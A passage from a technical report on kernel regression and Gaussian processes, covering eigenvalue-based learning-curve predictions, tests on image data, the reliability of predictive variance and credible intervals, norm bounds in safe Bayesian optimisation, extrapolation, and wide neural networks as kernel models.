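| Part of the squared size missed | 0.8% | 83% |
| Predicted test error | 0.12 | 1.42 |

Kernel B has a higher test error than predicting zero everywhere, which ignores the data and would give an error of 1.064. Kernel B needs about 775 examples to learn as much of the target as kernel A does with 40.

The first few examples already make kernel B worse. According to *The Eigenlearning Framework*, the error on a single eigenfunction initially rises, even without label noise, if its eigenvalue is below

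Σⱼ μⱼ² / (2(Σⱼ μⱼ + λ))

which is 0.025 here. With so few examples, the method mistakes the target for eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues.

### The overfitting factor

F is the test error when the labels are pure noise with variance 1. The noise in the test labels contributes 1, and the rest comes from fitting the noise in the training labels. When the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−a) and there is no penalty, F tends to a as the sample grows, which is the multiple of σ² that Mallinar and colleagues found.

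The factor is large when the eigenvalues drop sharply just after the n-th one. Suppose a kernel has 100 eigenvalues of 0.01 and the rest are negligible. The formula gives these values of F:

| Examples n | No penalty | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 99 | 100 | 2.1 |
| 110 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Near n = 100, the unpenalised fit uses almost only 100 eigenfunctions, so it fits nearly everything in the labels, including the noise, with those components. More data can then make predictions worse, but even a small penalty nearly removes this effect.

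### Which steps are proved

*The Eigenlearning Framework* proves this budget. Suppose each eigenfunction in turn is the target, and consider the average product of the target and the fitted function. With no penalty, these products add up to exactly n for every training set, provided the kernel matrix is invertible. With a penalty, the total is less than n.

The calculation of how the budget divides among the eigenfunctions is approximate because it replaces the eigenfunctions with independent Gaussian variables, as described at the start of this report. Sollich's derivation makes a different approximation. To calculate how one more example changes the error, he needs the average of a ratio, which he replaces with the ratio of the averages.

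Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove the test-error formula under conditions on the kernel's actual eigenfunctions. The leading eigenfunctions must rarely take extreme values. The rest must together add nearly the same amount to every diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and almost nothing to the other entries, so that they act as an extra penalty. The target function need not belong to the RKHS.

They verify these conditions for kernels that depend on the dot product, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. The relative error of the formula is then at most of order d^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. This bound is weak for d = 24, where d^(−1/4) is about 0.45, but in their simulations with up to 20,000 examples the formula closely followed the measured error, including its rises and falls. They also fitted images of handwritten digits with two Gaussian kernels and a neural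 tangent kernel, again without a penalty. After estimating the eigenvalues and the target's expansion from 25,000 labelled images, they again found close agreement.

The formula cannot hold for every kernel. Misiakiewicz and Saeed note that for some kernels the test error varies substantially from one training set to another at every sample size, so no single number describes it. The formula is also inexact for the Laplace interpolant in one dimension, as noted earlier. The circle example also has one input dimension, so its figures are approximate.

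### Gaussian processes with the wrong prior

In the GP setting, κ has a direct interpretation. If the assumed noise variance is σ², Sollich's equations imply that

nκ = σ² + the posterior variance averaged over inputs

If the true function is a draw from the prior, this is also the average test error. In the circle example, nκ is 0.40 for both kernels. Kernel A's actual error on the cosine is 0.12 and kernel B's is 1.42, but the average posterior variance is the same for both because it doesn't depend on the target.

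Sollich studied the case where the true function comes from one GP and the predictions come from another with a different kernel or noise variance. He assumed that the two kernels have the same eigenfunctions but different eigenvalues.

He first took inputs with d coordinates, each −1 or 1 with equal probability. As d grows, the eigenvalues for different polynomial degrees become widely separated. The GP then learns one degree at a time, as in the polynomial barrier described earlier, and the error plateaus between degrees. The height of each plateau is the variance of the true function in the degrees not yet learned, whichever kernel makes the predictions.

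Between plateaus the error can rise to a peak before it falls. The degrees that the GP has not yet learned act like label noise, which its assumed noise variance does not include. The GP can therefore overfit even if that variance exactly matches the real noise. The error had up to three peaks in simulations with d = 10 that used Gaussian kernels with different length-scales for the true function and the predictions. The formula predicted these peaks well, although Sollich had shown it to be exact only as d goes to infinity.

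His other example had one input, uniform on an interval whose ends are joined. If the true function comes from a Matérn prior with ν = 3/2, the formula gives these rates for the average squared error in large samples:

| Kernel used for prediction | Decay of the error |
|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | n^(−1/2) |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 (correct) | n^(−3/4) |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | n^(−1/2) |
| Gaussian | logarithmic |

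The predicted powers of n for the Matérn kernels agree with the squares of the contraction rates that van der Vaart and van Zanten later proved. Sollich's simulations were consistent with the predictions but covered too narrow a range of n to measure the powers.

Plateaus also appear in one dimension if the GP assumes far too little noise. The lower the assumed noise variance, the longer they last, and if it is zero, the error never leaves the plateau.

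Sollich explains why even a large amount of data may not correct a wrong prior when infinitely many eigenvalues are positive. The eigenvalues have a finite sum, so at every sample size n infinitely many of them are below σ²/n, and the prior still largely determines the corresponding components. A model with a fixed number of parameters has only finitely many positive eigenvalues, and its error eventually falls like 1/n if it can represent the target.

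### Predicting the eigenfunctions of real data

Using the formula on real data requires the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions. The usual method is to compute the kernel matrix for a large sample and find its eigenvectors numerically. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, replaced this step with an explicit formula for the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of rotation-invariant kernels.

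The formula comes from treating the inputs as Gaussian. Let γ₁, γ₂, … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, the perpendicular directions in which the coordinates are uncorrelated, and let z₁, z₂, … be those coordinates scaled to have variance 1. The approximate eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in the zⱼ. The first few Hermite polynomials are

1, z, (z² − 1)/√2, (z³ − 3z)/√6

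The eigenvalue of a product of total degree m is a coefficient c_m multiplied by one factor of γⱼ for each degree in zⱼ. For example, the eigenvalue for z₁z₂ is c₂γ₁γ₂. The coefficients depend only on the kernel and the total variance r². For the Gaussian kernel,

c_m = exp(−r²/ℓ²)/ℓ^(2m)

The case of one normally distributed input with variance γ shows where this comes from. The Gaussian kernel has the features exp(−x²/2ℓ²)·xᵐ/(ℓᵐ√m!). If ℓ is much larger than the spread of the data, the exponential is close to 1 and each feature is much smaller than the one before. The largest eigenvalue therefore belongs to a nearly constant function and the next to a multiple of x. The third belongs to x² minus its projection onto the constant function, which gives the second-degree Hermite polynomial. Higher degrees follow the same pattern.

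An exact solution exists for this case, so the approximation is easy to check. With γ = 1, the eigenvalues are:

| Degree | ℓ = 4, exact | ℓ = 4, approximate | ℓ = 1, exact | ℓ = 1, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.618 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 0.236 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.0029 | 0.0037 | 0.090 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 0.00016 | 0.00023 | 0.034 | 0.368 |

When the length-scale is four times the spread of the inputs, the approximation is good for low degrees but about 40 per cent too high at degree 3. It fails completely when the length-scale equals the spread.

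Karkada and colleagues prove that for Gaussian inputs the approximation becomes exact as the length-scale of a Gaussian kernel goes to infinity. They prove a similar result for dot-product kernels whose coefficients fall fast enough. For polynomial kernels, Rizzi and colleagues prove that the eigenvalue formula becomes exact as the variance is spread over more and more directions. They also prove the test-error formula in their setting. With no penalty, the error from noise peaks when n is near an integer power of d, and the peaks flatten as the input variances become more uneven.

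The eigenvalue formula gives the order in which a kernel learns different functions. Suppose a Gaussian kernel has ℓ = 2 and the inputs have a total variance of 1, with 20 per cent of it in the main direction. The second-degree polynomial in the main direction then has an eigenvalue of about 0.002, the same as a linear function of a direction with 1 per cent of the variance.

### Tests on images

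Karkada and colleagues tested the approximation on three collections of images. CIFAR-5m has more than five million synthetic pictures of animals and vehicles, SVHN has over 600,000 digits from photographs of house numbers, and the third is a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. To predict the test error at each sample size, they needed two measurements:

- the covariance matrix of the inputs, which gives the principal directions and their variances
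- the target's coefficients in the Hermite polynomials

They first compared the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions with those of numerically computed kernel matrices, using a Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-5m, a Laplace kernel on SVHN and a neural tangent kernel on ImageNet. The predictions were close in all three cases. They attribute most of the discrepancies among the smallest eigenvalues to the finite size of the kernel matrices.

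They then predicted test errors for artificial targets, such as single Hermite polynomials, and for real two-class tasks, such as distinguishing vehicles from animals on CIFAR-5m and even digits from odd ones on SVHN. Each measured curve averaged up to 50 trials, with a ridge penalty of 0.001 and 5,000 new test images per trial. The predicted and measured curves nearly coincided in the main experiments. For polynomial targets, the theory also predicted how many training examples bring the error down to 0.5, including the constant factor that asymptotic rates leave out. The evidence for the fit is a set of plots, with no summary statistic for the size of the prediction errors.

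Some of the agreement depended on how the data were prepared. For the Laplace and neural tangent kernels, Karkada and colleagues partly evened out the variances and rescaled every image to the same length. Without the rescaling, the predictions for a Laplace kernel with real labels were poor. Several of the Gaussian-kernel tests used neither step.

They also looked for conditions that break the approximation and found three. One is a short length-scale, as in the table above. With 30 Gaussian inputs whose total variance was 1, the predictions for a Gaussian kernel failed at length-scales of about 1 or less.

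Another problem, which affects the Laplace and neural tangent kernels, is data with too few important directions. The method uses the kernel's values on a sphere, so the inputs need to have similar lengths. Karkada and colleagues measure the number of important directions by an effective dimension, the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of the individual directions. They found that about 20 was usually enough for the Laplace kernel. Even then, the predicted eigenvalues for this kernel eventually grow with the degree and have an infinite sum. They avoid this by stopping at a degree between 5 and 10. The Gaussian kernel worked well even with a low effective dimension.

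The remaining condition is that the inputs look roughly Gaussian along their main directions. The approximation worked better on more complex data, becoming steadily worse from photographs to house numbers, handwritten digits and a table of mushroom characteristics. For the mushroom table, the predictions still followed the general trend, but the numbers were wrong. There is no precise test of whether a data set is Gaussian enough, so one has to check the predictions against a numerical calculation or measured errors.

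### Whether the calculation needs labels

Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the covariance matrix, and from it the approximate eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, and to calculate κ, the shares and the overfitting factor. These give the test error for any hypothetical target, but not for the actual one, which depends on the labels. For example, the same photographs of digits could be labelled by whether the digit is even or by whether it is below five.

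The target's coefficients therefore have to come from labels or from some other knowledge of the target. Karkada and colleagues used 80,000 labelled examples to estimate up to 30,000 coefficients. Ordinary linear regression on the polynomials gave poor estimates. Fitting one polynomial at a time worked for Gaussian inputs, but the polynomials overlap slightly on real images, so this method counted some of the target twice. They got accurate curves by first removing the overlaps, starting with the lowest degrees, and they treated whatever the polynomials did not explain as noise.

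The method is meant to predict the error only for training sets no larger than the labelled sample, because a complete expansion would be as hard to obtain as the target itself. It therefore does not save labels in this use. Its advantage is that one set of coefficients works for many kernels and penalties, whereas numerical eigenfunctions have to be recalculated for each kernel.

A simpler method is available to someone who only wants the test error at the current sample size. In the eigenvalue theory, the average training error is (λ/nκ)² times the test error, whatever the target. In the circle example this ratio is 0.026. One can estimate κ as 1 divided by the sum of the diagonal entries of (K + λI)⁻¹, and then divide the training error by the ratio. The result is

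n·yᵀ(K + λI)⁻²y / (trace of (K + λI)⁻¹)²

which statisticians have used since the 1970s under the name generalised cross-validation. Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that, under conditions like those for the test-error formula, it is accurate for a whole range of penalties at once, including zero. It can therefore also choose the penalty. It needs the training labels but no eigenfunctions, and unlike the full calculation it gives no forecast for a larger sample.

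### When new inputs follow a different distribution

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, applied the eigenvalue theory to inputs that are far from Gaussian. They used a simplified version of in-context learning, in which a language model infers a task from a few examples. Each input contains seven noisy examples of a linear rule with five coefficients, followed by a new point where the model must predict the rule's value. The training data come from a fixed set of 16 rules.

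The best predictor for the training distribution averages the 16 rules, giving more weight to those that fit the seven examples well. For a rule outside the set, ridge regression on the seven examples, which ignores the 16 rules, works better.

Because the inputs are not Gaussian, the Hermite polynomials are no longer orthogonal. Turnbull and Simon constructed the eigenfunctions by making polynomials of increasing degree orthogonal under the input distribution. They found that a rotation-invariant kernel first learns the average of the 16 rules. By the time it has learned the components of degree three, its predictions are close to those of ridge regression on the seven examples, so it also does well on new rules. The higher-degree components then move its predictions towards the 16 training rules.

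The theory predicts that, as the number of training inputs grows, the error on the training rules keeps falling, while the error on new rules reaches a minimum and then rises. Simulations agreed with the theory for up to 50,000 training inputs, and calculations extended its predictions to 10¹². Past that minimum, learning more of the target, which a consistent method must eventually do, makes the model worse on new rules.

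## Predictive variance and predictions away from the data

Every GP prediction comes with a variance, which people often use as an error bar. Universality does little to justify this use. It implies that the variance is positive at every new input when the data are finite, but the variance can still be far smaller than the squared prediction error.

The posterior variance v(x) does not depend on the labels, so for a given kernel, noise variance and set of inputs, the error bars are the same for every target. Koepernik and Pfaff (2021), in *Consistency of Gaussian Process Regression in Metric Spaces*, prove that the variance goes to zero if the kernel is continuous and the inputs keep returning to every part of the domain. To prove that the posterior mean converges to the target, they also assume that the target minus the prior mean lies in the RKHS. The theorem of van der Vaart and van Zanten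 covers other continuous targets if the kernel is universal, but the error can shrink much more slowly than the variance.

The quadratic kernel (1 + xy)² is an extreme case. Three noise-free measurements determine a quadratic, so the variance is then zero everywhere. If the target is the earlier zigzag, the prediction is still wrong by at least 1/2 somewhere.

With a universal kernel, the predictive variance v(x) at a new input x is never exactly zero, because some function in the RKHS is 0 at every training input and 1 at x. Without noise, the smallest squared norm of such a function is 1/v(x), so a tiny variance means that all such functions have very large norms.

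### How fast the Gaussian kernel's variance shrinks

Karvonen and Oates prove that for n noise-free measurements anywhere on an interval from a to b, the variance of a GP with a Gaussian kernel is at most

2 · (√2(b − a)/ℓ)²ⁿ / n!

at every point of the interval. If the interval is one length-scale long, this is about 6 × 10⁻⁴ for ten points and 9 × 10⁻¹³ for twenty. The prior variance is 1. The bound is the same whether the points cover the interval evenly or crowd into one corner.

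The proof uses polynomial interpolation. Without noise, v(x) is the largest squared error at x over all functions of RKHS norm at most 1, when the predictor is the best weighted sum of the n measured values. The polynomial of degree n − 1 through the measurements is also a weighted sum of those values, so v(x) is no larger than the polynomial's largest squared error at x over the same functions. The polynomial's error is at most (b − a)ⁿ/n! times the largest n-th derivative of the function. In the Gaussian RKHS, the n-th derivative of a function of norm 1 is at most √((2n)!/(2ⁿn!))/ℓⁿ. Because n! grows faster than the product of this bound and (b − a)ⁿ, the error tends to zero as n increases.

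This can make the error bars far too small. Suppose twenty noise-free measurements lie between 0 and 0.5, and ℓ = 1. The functions 1/2 − x and |x − 1/2| give identical labels there, so the GP makes the same prediction for both. At x = 1 they equal −0.5 and 0.5, so the prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, but the reported standard deviation is less than one millionth.

This is because functions in the Gaussian RKHS are analytic. If the target were also analytic, measurements in one corner would carry information about the whole domain. This is compatible with universality because the RKHS does contain functions close to |x − 1/2|, but their norms are so large that the prior gives them almost no weight.

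With several input variables, a similar bound holds when the inputs include a grid. The number of grid points per side, m, replaces n, and the bound has an extra factor of d. In two dimensions, a 10 × 10 grid gives a bound of about 0.001 if the domain is one length-scale wide. But if all the inputs lie on a line or a circle in the plane, the variance elsewhere stays above a positive limit, however many inputs there are.

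### Noise and tuned length-scales

Karvonen and Oates prove that if the inputs eventually fill some open region, however small, the predictive variance goes to zero on every bounded domain. The theorem holds for any noise variance and for every stationary kernel whose spectral density falls at least exponentially, but it gives no rate of convergence.

The effect of noise on the rate can be enormous. In the earlier example with two measurements, ℓ = 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the variance at x = 5 was 1.000. If there are instead 200 noise-free measurements between 0 and 1, the bound puts it below 10⁻³⁴. With noise variance 0.1, it is still at least 0.89 after 100,000 measurements. This follows from the inequality

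v(x) ≥ f(x)² / (‖f‖² + Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²/σ²)

which holds for every non-zero f in the RKHS. Taking f to be the bump centred at 5 gives the figure, since that bump is at most 0.0003 between 0 and 1.

Tuning the length-scale does not solve the problem for noise-free data. A shorter length-scale slows the fall of the variance, but Karvonen and Oates point out that it does so over the whole domain at once. They give the example of

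ℓ = √(2e) · (b − a) · n^(−1/2 + s/n − 1/(4n))

which is close to 2.3(b − a)/√n for large n. The variance then falls at least as fast as n^(−2s), a typical rate for a Matérn kernel with ν = s. With the Matérn kernel, the variance falls like this only where there are data. With the Gaussian kernel, it does so even in parts of the interval that contain none. A length-scale that varies across the domain could help, but it makes the model considerably more complicated.

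### Why Matérn kernels behave differently

For a Matérn kernel, Karvonen and Oates prove the lower bound

v(x) ≥ C · r^(2ν)

where r is the distance from x to the nearest training input, for r up to 1. The constant C > 0 does not depend on the number of inputs, their positions or the noise. The variance at a point can therefore vanish only if the inputs come arbitrarily close to it.

As noted earlier, the Matérn RKHS contains bumps that vanish outside a small ball. If every training input is at least a distance r from x, a bump that has height 1 at x and vanishes at distance r and beyond is zero at all of them. So v(x) is at least 1 divided by the bump's squared norm, however many training inputs there are. This argument does not work for the Gaussian kernel, because its RKHS contains no such bumps.

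For ν = 1/2 in one dimension, the variance at distance r beyond the last noise-free measurement is exactly 1 − exp(−2r/ℓ). If the last measurement is at x = 1 and ℓ = 1, the variance is 0.86 at x = 2 and 0.9997 at x = 5, however many measurements there are.

Infinitely differentiable kernels can also avoid the problem if they are not analytic. Gevrey kernels, for example, have a spectral density that falls like exp(−ρ‖ω‖^η) with η between 0 and 1. Their predictive variance has a lower bound that depends only on the distance to the nearest input, although this bound is much smaller than the Matérn one. The Gaussian, Matérn and Gevrey kernels are all universal, so universality does not determine whether a kernel's predictive variance has such a bound.

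### Numerical precision and the choice of kernel

A tiny variance also makes the calculation unstable. The condition number of the kernel matrix K, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, measures how much solving the equations can amplify rounding errors. For a stationary kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the condition number is at least 1/v(x), where x is any one of the inputs and v(x) is the noise-free variance at x given the other inputs.

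Karvonen and Oates computed the condition number for evenly spaced points on an interval of length 1, with ℓ = 2. For the Gaussian kernel, it passed with eight points 10¹⁶, which is roughly the limit of double-precision arithmetic. Their theorem gives a value of at least 10²⁴ for 21 points. The Matérn kernels with ν = 1/2 and 3/2 were far more stable.

Software usually deals with ill-conditioning by adding a small number, called a nugget, to the diagonal of K. The default is 10⁻⁸ in the GP package GPy and 10⁻⁶ in GPyTorch. Adding a nugget is equivalent to assuming noise in the labels, and Karvonen and Oates object to changing the model merely to make an arbitrary choice of kernel computable. If the data really are noisy, the problem largely disappears. For 1,000 measurements and a noise variance of 0.1, the condition number of K + σ²I is at most about 10,000.

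They recommend never using the Gaussian kernel as a default and suggest a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 or 5/2 instead. They accept that the Gaussian kernel often works and consider it far less dangerous with noisy data than with exact interpolation. They also note that support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel and a well-chosen length-scale learn at nearly the minimax rate. Their case is strongest for noise-free computer simulations with gaps in the inputs and weaker for noisy data that cover the domain.

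### Whether credible intervals contain the true function

A 95 per cent credible interval at x consists of the values within 1.96 posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean. The posterior gives the unknown value a 95 per cent probability of lying there. The interval's frequentist coverage is how often it would contain f₀(x) if the true function f₀ stayed fixed and the experiment were repeated many times with fresh noise. Averaged over functions f₀ drawn from the prior, the coverage is exactly 95 per cent if the assumed noise variance is correct. For a single fixed function, it can be much higher or lower.

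The most favourable results apply when the prior is no smoother than the target. Yang, Bhattacharya and Pati (2017), in *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression*, study this case with one input variable and a known noise variance. The intervals then have the minimax-optimal width and contain the true value slightly more often than their nominal level. For uniformly distributed inputs, the coverage of a 95 per cent interval tends to 97.6 per cent when the prior's smoothness is 2 and to 96.9 per cent when it is 3. Yang and colleagues prove similar results for bands that must contain the whole function.

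The eigenvalue calculation explains the extra coverage. If the posterior mean recovers a share L of a component, noise contributes about L²σ²/n to the variance of the estimate, while the posterior variance of that component is about Lσ²/n. Since L is less than 1, the error bars are wider than the noise alone requires. At smoothness 2, noise accounts for three quarters of the posterior variance. An interval of ±1.96 posterior standard deviations is then ±2.26 standard deviations of the noise in the estimate, which gives the 97.6 per cent coverage.

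If the prior is too smooth, the posterior mean flattens real features of the target and the intervals do not allow for the resulting error. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, prove this for a close approximation to the Gaussian kernel in an idealised regression model, with the length-scale chosen to make the data most probable. Their credible sets are balls around the posterior mean that contain, say, 95 per cent of the posterior probability. For every target whose i-th coefficient shrinks in proportion to i^(−β−1/2), up to constant factors, the probability that the ball contains it tends to zero as data accumulate, even if the ball is widened by a constant factor.

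The selected length-scale is slightly too long, and the radius of the ball shrinks faster than the minimax rate by a power of ln n, which is more accurate than any estimator can be for all such targets. But for a class of analytic targets, widening the ball by a large enough constant raises the coverage to nearly 100 per cent.

Hadji and Szábo also ran simulations of ordinary regression with a Gaussian kernel, a noise variance of 0.5 and a target of limited smoothness. They tried two corrections. One multiplies the interval width by ln n, and the other multiplies the fitted inverse length-scale by ln n, which makes the fit rougher. The table gives the coverage of 95 per cent intervals over 100 repetitions.

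| Method | At x = 0.25, n = 100 | At x = 0.25, n = 1,000 | At the target's peak, n = 100 | At the target's peak, n = 1,000 | Average width, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84% | 57% | 1% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Wider interval | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Rougher fit | 98% | 97% | 35% | 50% | 0.43 |

The standard method's coverage gets worse with more data at x = 0.25 but stays between 92 and 98 per cent at x = 0.75, so checking the intervals at a few points could easily miss the problem. The rougher fit works well at x = 0.25 but still misses the peak half the time.

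No statistical method can remove this difficulty completely, because confidence sets cannot in general both shrink at the best rate for every degree of smoothness and keep their coverage for every function. A target function can have fine detail that is too faint to detect in the data but large enough to put the function outside the set. Theorems that establish both properties therefore exclude targets with much more fine detail than their coarser features suggest.

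*Linear methods for non-linear inverse problems* (2024) likewise reports that coverage tends to 100 per cent for fixed priors rougher than the target, but that tuning the prior on the data cannot guarantee coverage for all targets. In one simulation in *Adaptation using spatially distributed Gaussian Processes* (2023), a Matérn prior gives intervals that are too narrow and rarely contain the true value. Reliable intervals are easier to obtain for a single average. *Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) proves that, under suitable conditions and with a known noise variance, credible intervals for an integral have at least the stated coverage in the limit, for both Matérn and Gaussian priors.

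### Guaranteed error bounds need a bound on the norm

Some applications need a guarantee for one fixed target function. Safe Bayesian optimisation, for example, uses a GP to search for the maximum of an unknown function without trying any input where the function is below a safety threshold. Engineers use it to tune controllers on real machines, where a bad setting could cause damage. SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, uses a lower bound of the form m(x) − β√v(x) to decide which inputs are safe.

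A valid β exists if f₀ is in the RKHS. For Gaussian noise of variance σ² ≤ 1, one can use

β = ‖f₀‖ + √(ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

With probability at least 1 − δ, f₀ then stays within β√v(x) of the posterior mean at every input and every sample size. In the two-point example with δ = 0.01, the second term is 3.7. For the same data, kernel and prediction, the error bound at x = 0.5 is ±1.4 if ‖f₀‖ = 1 and ±4.0 if ‖f₀‖ = 10.

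Using the formula therefore requires an upper bound on the norm, which universality does not provide. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, note that SafeOpt implementations generally replace β with a fixed number such as 2, which invalidates the guarantee. They ran the algorithm 10,000 times on a function from a Gaussian RKHS, with δ = 0.01 where the formula applies:

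| How β is set | Runs that tried an unsafe input |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula, with the norm wrongly set to 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Formula, with the true norm | 0 |

They knew the true norm only because they had constructed the function themselves. They found no way to derive an upper bound on the norm from the knowledge that engineers usually have. Formulas for the norm use the function's Fourier transform, its eigenfunction coefficients or its exact values at many points, and finitely many exact values give only a lower bound. Assuming a very large upper bound for safety can make the error bounds so wide that the algorithm finds no new input it may try.

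Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, argue that assuming f₀ is in the RKHS is not very restrictive, because with a universal kernel, for any ε, some function in the RKHS is within ε of f₀. But β depends on the norm of that function. In the earlier Matérn example, with constants set to 1, the norm is 10 for ε = 0.1 and 100 for ε = 0.01. A safety guarantee would need known values for both ε and the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, also consider RKHS membership a harmless assumption in most cases, but call assuming a known norm bound "a severe limitation".

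Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from data. They generate many random RKHS functions that fit the measurements, and use a value near the top of these functions' norms as the estimate. The guarantee assumes that the target's norm is an independent draw from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. The measurements cannot confirm this assumption, because the target's norm also depends on how the target behaves between them.

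Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, instead compute the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant on denser and denser sets of points. These norms rise towards the norm of the target, and if the target is somewhat smoother than the RKHS requires, the gap shrinks like a power of the spacing between points. Fitting a curve to the computed norms gives an estimate of the target's norm. The method needs noise-free measurements that are safe to take, and it covers only kernels of finite smoothness. The paper leaves out the Gaussian kernel, partly because its RKHS is so small and partly because the necessary theory is missing. The estimate can be too low if the target has a spike narrower than the gaps between the points.

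Another option is to base safety on a maximum slope L. If a measurement y at input x has an error of at most E, then any input x′ with

y − E − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ h

is safe, where h is the threshold. With y = 1, E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0, every input within 0.45 of x is safe. Fiedler and colleagues use this rule for safety and the GP only to decide which safe input to try next, so a poor kernel can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. Engineers can sometimes derive a maximum slope from physics, although *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that this is not trivial either.

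Many newer methods still assume a known norm or norm bound, including those in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) mentions universal kernels as an option when little is known about the system, but also assumes a known bound on the norm.

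### Predictions outside the training region

As the two-point example showed, a universal kernel can still predict poorly far from the data. Predictions there also vary greatly between universal kernels.

The exponential kernel exp(xy) is universal on every bounded, closed interval, as shown earlier. The table compares its predictions with those of two other universal kernels, using the same two measurements (1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1) and a noise variance of 0.1.

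| Input x | Gaussian, ℓ = 1 | Matérn, ν = 1/2, ℓ = 1 | Exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.26 | 0.01 | −2.18 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −69.3 |

The predictions are similar between the measurements but very different at x = 5. A GP with the exponential kernel gives a standard deviation of about 270,000 there, but kernel ridge regression gives the same prediction with no measure of its uncertainty.

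Whether predictions can grow without limit depends partly on k(x, x). By the reproducing property, the absolute value of the prediction at x is at most the fitted function's norm times √k(x, x). For the Gaussian and Matérn kernels, k(x, x) = 1, so predictions stay bounded everywhere. For the exponential kernel, k(x, x) = exp(x²), so the bound grows very quickly as x moves away from zero.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) applies this reasoning to neural networks. The prediction of a fully trained, infinitely wide network, averaged over random starting weights, equals the posterior mean of a noise-free GP with the neural tangent kernel. For fully connected networks with ReLU or similar units, k(x, x) grows without limit as the input gets larger, and the paper proves that the average predictions are unbounded for some finite training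 set.

Layer normalisation rescales the values within a layer, separately for each input, to have mean 0 and variance 1, so making an already large input larger has little further effect. A single such layer anywhere in the network keeps k(x, x) below a constant C. If the n training labels have absolute value at most M, the average prediction then has absolute value at most M√(Cn/λ) at every input, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. This bound can be large if two training inputs are nearly identical, because λ is then close to zero.

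This guarantee depends on how training selects the weights. Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalisation have weights that fit the training data equally well but produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. Gradient training from the usual random initialisation avoids these weights in the infinite-width limit.

They also trained finite networks, with two hidden layers of 128 units, on one-dimensional data from a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic. Beyond the data, the predictions continued roughly in a straight line without layer normalisation but soon levelled off with it, wherever in the network it was placed. Levelling off prevents extreme outputs but does not make the predictions accurate. When the target is a straight line, the error of a prediction that levels off grows without limit, while a prediction that continues the trend can remain close to the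 target.

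## Wide neural networks as kernel models, tested on images

As its layers get wider, a neural network with random weights approaches a GP, and in one limit training such a network amounts to regression with a fixed kernel. Many of these kernels are universal, as is the Gaussian kernel, but they differ greatly in accuracy. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a Gaussian kernel classifies about 60 per cent correctly, while the best kernel derived from a network had reached 91 per cent by 2023.

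### From random weights to a Gaussian process

Take a network with one hidden layer of H units:

f(x) = b + v₁h(x; u₁) + … + v_H h(x; u_H)

Here uⱼ holds the weights into unit j, and h is the function that each unit computes. Draw all the weights independently, giving b a variance of σ_b² and each vⱼ a mean of zero and a variance of ω²/H. The output is then a sum of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its values at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as H grows. The limit is a GP with the kernel

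k(x, x′) = σ_b² + ω²·E[h(x; u)h(x′; u)]

Radford Neal proved this in the 1990s without calculating the kernel for particular networks. Williams calculated the kernel for two kinds of unit in *Computing with infinite networks* (1996). With units shaped like a Gaussian bump, the average in the formula is a Gaussian kernel multiplied by factors that decay away from the origin. With sigmoid units, which rise smoothly from −1 to 1, the average is close to 1 − 2θ/π for inputs far from the origin, where θ is the angle between them. Such inputs therefore have a negative score when they point in opposite directions, whereas Gaussian and Matérn kernels are always positive.

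Williams also compared finite networks with their infinite-width GP limit, using data drawn from that GP with one input variable. The finite networks usually needed hundreds of hidden units to predict about as well as the GP, although ten were sometimes enough.

Most later work uses ReLU units, which output max(0, t). For inputs of length 1 with dot product t, and with suitably scaled weights and no bias terms, the kernel is

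κ(t) = (t(π − arccos t) + √(1 − t²))/π

Bietti and Bach (2020) explain in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* that each further hidden layer applies κ again. Two perpendicular inputs have a score of 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.49 with two and 0.60 with three.

### Training as kernel regression

The GP above describes a network before training. Sutherland (2024), in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, explains what gradient descent does to a very wide network. Let w be the list of all its weights and w₀ their starting values. While the weights stay close to w₀,

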